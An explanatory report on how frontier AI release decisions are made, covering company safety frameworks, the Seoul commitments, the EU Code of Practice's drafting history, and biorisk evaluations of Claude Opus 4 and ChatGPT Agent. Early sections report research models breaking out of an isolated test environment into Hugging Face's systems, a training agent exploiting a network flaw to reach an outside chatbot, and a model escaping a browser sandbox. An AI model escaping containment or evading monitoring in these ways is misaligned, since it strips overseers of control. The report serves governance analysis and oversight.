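# Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model: advance conditions, outside approval and public disclosure

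## What a release decision is and who takes it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, and before a new one is released to the public, someone has to judge whether its risk is acceptable. This go/no-go decision also covers whether the company continues developing a model and whether it lets its own staff use it.

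OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which guides the company's releases, deals with severe harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Both documents cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

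People who agree that somebody must make this judgment still disagree about which conditions a developer can set before seeing any test results, and when a body outside the company should have to approve the release. They also disagree about how much the company should publish if some of the evidence would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

### When a developer decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's news report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In practice, there are more decisions to make than there are stages.

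The earliest decision comes before a training run begins, when there is no finished model to test and the developer has to rely on forecasts and the behavior of earlier models. OpenAI faced it in the summer of 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its research models broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier.

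A developer can also pause development partway through. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the July break-in. On September 20, an agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI then paused again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

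The company's own staff use the model next. At OpenAI, the model then leaves isolation and gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. It must first pass tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend (alignment) and of how easily monitors can follow what it does. These tests miss some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways no earlier evaluation had caught. OpenAI paused access to the model as a result.

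Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires less at this point. Measures against misuse must bring the risk down to an acceptable level before external deployment, but not before internal use. That is reasonable where the danger is a malicious customer, but it would not help with an event like the one in July, which happened without one. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, the framework does extend the requirement to high-risk internal use.

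Many developers then give vetted users access to a model first and add more users as evidence accumulates, a practice called staged access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organizations and would reach paying customers "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers had access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

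General release suddenly increases the number and variety of users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI adds tests by outside parties before general release of its most capable models. A company can also reconsider its decision after release. OpenAI has committed to considering every six months whether to update its risk assessment of its most capable models, and to reassessing if a model's abilities change materially or a serious incident undermines the case for release. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it by cutting off access, but a company that has published the model's open weights, the parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, cannot recall the copies.

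### What the decision rests on

Most company policies start from a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability chosen in advance that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, for example, if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The next level, Critical, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding it.

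Testers check whether a model has reached a threshold by trying to get it to do whatever a determined attacker could. At OpenAI, they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. They start with automated tests, with scores set in advance as warning signs. Slower work, such as expert attacks or laboratory studies, can follow. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

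One test score is seldom enough to determine a model's risk level, as the assessment of Astra shows. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Based on all this evidence, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first model it had given that rating.

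When the evidence is uncertain, a developer can keep a safety margin between the measured result and the limit. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

The next body of evidence concerns safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behavior of a model, such as encrypting its weights or blocking requests for help with a nerve agent. Developers test safeguards by attacking them. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cybersecurity requests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, and separate filters and account monitoring would have to catch those.

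Assessing the risk that remains after safeguards takes judgment, and the result depends on what the model is compared with. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses after safeguards, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. If a model would help one attacker in a thousand despite its filters, that is its absolute risk. If a rival's free model already gives all thousand the same help, the first model's marginal risk is close to zero.

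Google DeepMind takes into account the models already on the market when it decides whether a risk of misuse is acceptable. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than the rival's and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk. One problem with this kind of reasoning is that several developers can each find their marginal risk small while the total risk grows. Another, which Williams and Freund raise in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that a company wanting to proceed has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it is not.

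OpenAI describes its finding on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment", and Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective, so it matters a great deal who makes these judgments.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads the test reports and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's framework, management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reject their advice or decide without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

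Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's policy. When a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects company directors, must approve the assessment behind it. Since April 2026, the trust can also ask for outside reviewers and must approve the company's choice of them, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Google DeepMind leaves acceptance of some risks to an "appropriate governance function". A commentary on its policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

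Outside approval is a rule or practice by which a release needs the consent of a body outside the company. Medicines need it in most countries, where the manufacturer runs the trials and a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. None of the arrangements above is outside approval. Anthropic's trust comes closest, but it is part of the company's own structure.

External review is weaker because the outside body can examine and criticize the decision but cannot block it. For example, an independent laboratory may report that a model's filters are easy to defeat, and the company may release the model anyway. Companies have been cautious about promising even this. OpenAI says it will use independent testers when it thinks a release warrants them and "when available and feasible". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's policy requires review of its risk assessments only if the model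 is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and only if the company has cut a significant amount from the published text.

### What the company publishes

When developers release a model, they normally publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It might report that the model reached a certain threshold, how often it refused dangerous requests and which problems remain. For Astra, OpenAI also published a shorter account, *Safety overview* (2026), which begins by stating that the model had reached Critical. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models and gives the company's reasons for proceeding.

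The published versions of these documents leave out some information that fuller versions contain, a practice called redaction. A company might report that testers found a way past its filters but delete the wording that worked. It might also delete a trade secret, such as an unpublished method for training a model at half the usual cost. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. OpenAI reserves the right to redact for safety or to protect intellectual property. Readers of the public version often cannot tell which reason led to a redaction.

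### The promises made at Seoul

Companies wrote the first of these policies voluntarily. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025), and Google DeepMind on May 17, 2024.

Four days after that, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a common set of promises by companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. They agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how they chose them. If they could not keep a model's risk below the thresholds, they would not "develop or deploy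 a model or system at all".

The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. The UK government announced that 27 countries had agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds. The companies were also due to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers that had published policies at some point before the revisions of 2026. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, were not among the twelve.

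The Seoul text touches on all three disputed questions, and each has proved hard. A company that promises to stop at a threshold is fixing a condition in advance, and it may be wrong about what it will face. In April 2025, when it had no model at the Critical level, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When Astra approached that level in August 2026, the company paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and announced that it would revise the framework. Whether this was the promised halt depends on when the safeguards count as specified, and OpenAI's posts from those weeks do not settle that. A looser condition would have avoided the problem but given outsiders less to hold the company to.

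The signatories' only promise about outsiders was to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risk. An outsider with the power to approve a release would need much more information, including unpublished test results, the attacks that worked and perhaps details of training. Each additional person who holds this material makes a leak more likely.

Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to be open with the public except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share what they withheld with trusted parties, including their home governments. The exception is sensible, because a full account of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it, and competitors read system cards too. But each company decides for itself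 when the exception applies, and it may withhold exactly what the public would need to check whether it had kept its own conditions. The November 2024 draft of the EU's Code of Practice was meant to cover advance conditions, outside approval and public disclosure in one document.

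## The EU Code of Practice: from draft approval rules to the final text

The EU's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024. It places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which in the Act means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A company with such a model must assess and reduce that risk. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Code of Practice fills in the specifics. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may sign the Code and follow it, or show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

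Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The first draft came out on November 14, 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the Washington think tank CSIS. The final text followed on July 10, 2025. Between drafts, the experts held workshops with AI companies and invited written comments, receiving 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

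### What the first draft proposed

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) based the release decision on two documents. Each company would write a Safety and Security Framework, a general policy like those OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. It would also write a Safety and Security Report on each model. Measure 14 specified what the framework had to include about the go/no-go decision.

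The company had to state the conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model, or withdraw or delete one already in use. These conditions applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. It also had to state what would then allow it to proceed, such as better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis. A model that failed the company's conditions could therefore still have been released if the company argued that the benefits outweighed the risk.

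The last part of Measure 14 required companies to specify when their decisions would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It did not require companies to obtain approval, and a company could perhaps have complied by writing that it would never need anyone's authorization. Still, the wording implied that some releases would need it. Measure 20 supported this reading, because it required companies to send the AI Office their reports before making the decisions that the reports dealt with, which would have put the office in a good position to object.

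Measure 17 added independent expert testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office and other outside evaluators. The drafters were unsure how far to take this and attached open questions. They asked when such testing was appropriate and when it would be unnecessary or even counterproductive. They also asked whether experts should start before or during training, how much access and time they should get for risks of different sizes, and who would count as a suitable evaluator when the industry was so young.

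Under Measure 22, companies would publish their frameworks and reports. They could redact information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk or disproportionately harm commercial interests, which are almost the same terms as in the Seoul commitments.

Alongside this measure, the drafters asked at what point transparency starts to increase risk instead of helping others reduce it. A report that a certain kind of prompt defeats a company's filters helps attackers, but it also lets other developers check their own models for the same weakness. Which effect is larger depends on how precisely the company describes the prompt and how quickly others can fix the flaw. The drafters also asked how burdensome publication would be, given that companies already publish system cards.

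### How the authorization wording disappeared

The second draft appeared on December 19, 2024, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site. In the five weeks since the first draft, the drafters had dropped any suggestion of compulsory approval. Under Measure 13.4 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies still had to say whether and when outsiders would have input into their decisions, but the measure "does not require such involvement or authorisation". The drafters cited the Seoul commitments, which had asked for no more than this, as a precedent.

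The drafters said they made this change in response to feedback, without saying whose. In their notes on related measures, they wrote that AI companies feared outside assessment before release could lead to a "de facto pre-approval regime". Companies also worried that submitting a report to the AI Office might imply that they needed its approval. In response, the drafters moved the report's deadline to the moment of release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. They also clarified that a company need not follow its outside assessors' recommendations, as long as it records the disagreement. The same fear probably explains the change to the authorization wording, though the drafters did not say so directly.

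Measure II.1.4 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, covered only "input from external actors". The draft still mentioned authorization in a proposed recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, which would confirm that companies needed neither input nor authorization. The final *Code of Practice* (2025) drops the reference to authorization. Under Measure 1.1, a company describes whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed and, if so, by what process, so a company that consults nobody can comply by saying so.

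The loss of the first draft's approval rules may matter less than it seems, because the AI Act has no procedure for approving a general-purpose model before release, and a voluntary code could not have given the AI Office a power that the Act did not. At most, the first draft would have led some companies to name the cases in which they would wait for someone else's consent, which they are still free to do.

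### The final rule on when to proceed

By contrast, the drafters made the rules on advance conditions stricter. The first draft only required companies to describe their conditions for stopping. Under Measure 4.2 of the final text, signatories will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The measure has no exception based on cost-benefit analysis.

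Measure 4.1 sets out how a company makes that determination. The company first identifies the systemic risks from its model. It must always consider four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

For each of these risks, the company defines risk tiers, which are essentially capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, so that a threshold always remains as the company's models improve. For risks outside the compulsory four, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

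In one example from the third draft, a model reached an unacceptable tier if it could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at no more than the cost of human experts. The company would need a very high level of security before its model reached that tier. The drafters noted that such security did not yet exist, so a company that adopted the tier would have to keep its models below it.

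The company must next explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify these criteria. It does not have to halt when a model reaches a tier. It can decide, for instance, to accept the model once it has put in place the safeguards that its framework lists for that tier.

The company must include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin has to allow for later gains in the model's capability, the chance that users will get around the safeguards, and errors in the assessment, such as testers failing to bring out everything the model can do.

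An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a company has decided that a score of 60% on a test of cyberattack skills is its limit. Its new model scores 48%. The company estimates that better tools and further training could add 8 points after release, and it allows another 8 points for measurement error:

48 + 8 + 8 = 64

The measured score is 12 points below the limit, but the total with both allowances is above it, so the company cannot rule out that the model will reach the limit. With only one of the allowances, the total would have been 56 and the model would have passed.

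The result also depends on how the company combines the two allowances. Adding them assumes that both turn out badly at once. If the company treated them as independent errors, it could instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, as scientists often do with measurement errors:

48 + √(8² + 8²) ≈ 59.3

With this method, the model would narrowly pass. Simple addition seems the better choice here because later gains are likely, while a random error can go either way. But the Code only requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk, so a company that chooses its method after seeing the score can decide whether the model passes. The third draft asked companies to use best efforts to express their margins in numbers where possible, but the final text does not.

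Under Measure 4.2, if a company finds that a risk is unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must reduce the risk before proceeding. It holds back or restricts the model as necessary, or withdraws it if it is already on the market. It adds safeguards and then repeats the assessment from the beginning. The company in the example might also run a more careful test. If that reduced the allowance for measurement error from 8 points to 3, the total would fall to 59 and the company could proceed.

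The main weakness of this rule is that each company writes its own tiers. The second draft would have required a scale that was "fixed and comparable" across signatories. The drafters removed this requirement from the third draft because it conflicted with letting companies define tiers differently. As a result, two companies could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the Code.

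Companies also have some freedom over timing. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the legal test for systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It must then finalize its framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release. The framework should therefore usually be in place before the final tests. The company may revise it later if it records what it changed and why.

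### When independent evaluators must test the model

The second draft weakened the requirement for outside testing, and later versions strengthened it again. The second draft required outside assessors for a given risk only if the company lacked the expertise to assess it or could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market (a test of marginal risk). The third draft required independent assessment unless the company could deem the model "sufficiently safe". Appendix 3.5 of the final text keeps independent evaluation as the default, with two exceptions.

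One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The new model may score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually choose one of its own. This exception suits minor updates and smaller versions of existing models. A model that advances the frontier would not normally qualify, because it would score higher than its predecessors.

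The other exception applies if the company started looking for a qualified evaluator early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not find one. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as a further source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the example above, the company might raise its allowance for measurement error from 8 points to 10, which would make the total 66.

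Evaluators must be experts in the risk concerned, have good information security and agree to protect confidential information. They must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. The company must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The drafters consider 20 business days enough time for most evaluations.

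The company must report whether and how the external evaluators' findings informed its decision, but it does not need their approval and can release the model against their advice.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

Before it releases a model, the company writes a Model Report, the successor to the first draft's Safety and Security Report. Measure 7.2 of the *Code of Practice* requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. The company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. In the example, one such condition would be a new software tool that raised the model's score by more than 8 points. If such a condition arises, the company must update the report.

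The company must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders had any input. Other parts of the report contain the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Readers can use the samples to check whether the scores give a fair picture of what the model did.

Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office access to this report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security laws require. This exception could keep the AI Office from seeing an American company's evidence on some of the gravest risks, such as nuclear or biological weapons, if the US government restricts that information.

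The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any information on major changes in the risk landscape. A model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office received the complete test results, whereas the first draft had required the report before the release decision.

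Companies can give the AI Office more information than they give the public partly because Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, in particular trade secrets and other intellectual property, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. This answers most of the commercial objection to submitting an unredacted report, since the AI Office does not compete with the company and may not share the report with its competitors. Because the report could still be stolen, the Code allows companies to send it through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies.

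The public gets much less information, and the amount shrank with each draft. Companies told the drafters that publishing their reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The second draft therefore allowed them to publish system cards or similar documents instead. The third draft required publication only "where necessary" for others to assess and reduce systemic risk.

Measure 10.2 of the final text keeps that condition and requires only a summary of the framework and the report. The summary of the report must include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. For models that qualify as similarly safe or safer, the company does not have to publish even this. (California and New York have since imposed publication duties of their own.)

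The rule on redaction also changed. In the first draft, a company that wanted to withhold commercial information had to weigh the harm from revealing it against the benefit to society. The final text allows removals "to protect sensitive commercial information" and does not mention the benefit to society. For example, a company might have a secret training method that makes its models cheaper but their reasoning harder to monitor. There would have been a good case for telling the public about the method under the first draft, but the final text lets the company leave it out of the summary, although it should tell the AI Office.

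### Objections and replies

Some of the objections to outside testing were legal. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for the external tests in the Code's first draft. Recital 114 of the Act refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", which companies could take to mean that the choice was theirs. The drafters replied in the second draft that they interpreted the recital as allowing them to specify when outside assessment was appropriate. The phrase is vague enough to make both readings plausible.

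Companies also argued that there were too few competent evaluators and that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, defended mandatory assessment against such objections. They compare relying on internal tests to writing and grading one's own exam. Testers have a lot of discretion over how they test a general-purpose model, and a company with money at stake may use it in its own favor. They add that EU law already requires third-party assessment of syringes and boilers, and yearly outside scrutiny of very large online platforms.

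Online platforms are a good comparison, because auditors also had little experience with them when the EU began to require audits. The comparison with boilers is weaker, because inspectors know how much pressure a boiler must withstand, and nobody has a comparable standard for loss of control over an AI model.

Soder and Oueslati respond to the shortage of evaluators by arguing that a firm requirement would encourage new ones to enter the market. They proposed outside assessment by default, with exemptions only for companies that had searched for four weeks without success. The second exception in the final text is very similar, since its 20 business days equal four weeks.

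They also reject the claim that the requirement would stifle innovation. Small European firms that build products on a large model cannot force its developer to prove that the model is safe, and an independent assessment would give them that information. They consider the cost minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training, though they do not estimate it.

Civil society groups had the opposite complaint. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in its response to the third draft that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first. It objected to the narrower range of risks and the apparently weaker protection for whistleblowers, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

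Hugging Face's comments on the same draft, *EU AI Act*, praised the greater openness about how developers decide on releases. But the company objected to weaker transparency requirements overall, which it considered a particular concern for smaller organizations.

The drafters responded to such criticism by saying that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and that the result was still the best framework of its kind in the world. They could also point out that the AI Office sees the full reports, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody can check what companies do. But a small developer or an academic who wants to examine the evidence still has only the summary.

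### What the AI Office can do after release

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which described these powers before they took effect.

The AI Act arranges these powers roughly in order of severity. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information from a company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

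Article 93 then allows the Commission to order a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission requires any of these measures, the AI Office may open a dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers binding.

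Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order.

Some proposed US laws would require a company to convince a regulator to approve a model before releasing it. Under the AI Act, the company decides whether to release the model, and the AI Office has to find a reason to intervene. If the Office is short of staff or slow to read a report, the model remains available and may cause harm before the Office acts. If the model has open weights, an order to withdraw it would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

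Acting after release lets the AI Office draw on evidence from real use, which no regulator has at the time of approval, and avoids delaying harmless models. The Code helps provide this evidence by requiring signatories to report serious incidents. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved.

The threat of a recall may also make companies more careful before release, but the powers have applied for only four months, so it is too early to tell. Much will depend on whether the AI Office has enough qualified people to question a company's tests. When the Code's chairs and vice-chairs for safety and security published the final text, they praised the office's existing staff but said it needed many more. They recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and hiring faster and at higher pay, as the UK's AI Security Institute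 had done. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

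## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent: releases under precautionary safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model under stronger safeguards than they had used before, without having established that the model needed them. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted. The main worry in both cases was that the model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

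### The rules each company had published

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on May 14 linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level combines a deployment standard, which limits misuse, with a security standard, which protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic had released all its models before Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse harmful requests and securing their weights against most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It also required strong protection of the weights against criminals, terrorists and most other attackers without state backing.

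Two of the thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. A model that reached this threshold needed both ASL-3 standards. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state, and Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for such a model.

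Two more thresholds concerned AI research. A model at AI R&D-4 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and one at AI R&D-5 could dramatically speed up AI progress. For a model at AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals.

To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below every threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed a threshold, apply ASL-3 and then confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

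OpenAI set two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reached High if it could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reached Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. A model at High in biology needed security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. A Critical model also needed safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release it.

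OpenAI also promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. However, its framework had no equivalent of Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases and left those cases to the judgment of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" tests. If a model does badly on one, the company can be confident that the model is below the threshold. "Rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are much harder to run because they usually require trials with people.

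Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes one such trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% for the control group, 63% with Opus 4, and 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time.

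In another test, the models worked through two long virology tasks on their own, with several attempts at each. The table shows the results of both tests and of a set of knowledge questions that Deloitte staff wrote.

| Test | Limits set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (score relative to control group) | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
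| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Knowledge questions (answers better than experts') | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Opus 4 was within the acceptable range in the planning trial, but Anthropic decided that its ratio of 2.53 was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. That was sensible, because the ratio compares the averages of two small groups. The control group's average of 25% was uncertain by 13 points either way. If it had been 20%, the same plans from Opus 4's users would have given a ratio of 3.15, which is over the limit. In effect, Anthropic applied a safety margin like the one the EU Code now requires. On the other hand, every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude.

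Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps toward a weapon but still made mistakes that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Some of the other tests were no longer informative. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the human experts' average of 22.1% on a virology test by the nonprofit SecureBio, so that test could no longer rule anything out. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, but Anthropic considers the hand grading unreliable. The company also acknowledges that it does not know how well help with a written exercise translates into help with a real weapon. It is unclear how much hands-on laboratory skill matters.

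The decision on Sonnet 4 is easier to dispute. Anthropic released it under ASL-2, although it scored above the 50% limit on both virology tasks. Those tests therefore had not ruled out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic relied instead on the planning trial and on Deloitte's opinion that Sonnet 4 was clearly less capable than Opus 4. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably weaker than the released version. Anthropic planned further analysis and did not expect it to change the result.

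### The evidence on ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent can search the web, operate a browser and run code to complete a task. It belongs to the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In several of the biology tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it did little or no better than its predecessors:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did not beat earlier models. Even the much older GPT-4o had scored above the human average of 40%.
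- On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other OpenAI models tested but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs.
- On questions about knowledge that people normally pick up only by working in a laboratory, it scored above 63%, a level that four in five PhD experts did not exceed, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%.

Outside testers found a larger difference. Eight SecureBio staff tried a version that rarely refused requests. They gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. This is weak evidence, because ten questions is a small sample and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. In two other tests, the agent did worse than o3, apparently because the product had changed during testing and was answering after a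 single short step. SecureBio still concluded that the agent's ability to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Some of its errors could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

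Finally, OpenAI ran a trial with novices, who were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes, one with only search engines and the other with the agent as well. On abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent (38 people) and 50.5% with it (48 people). On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the agent (48 people) and 36.9% with it (33 people).

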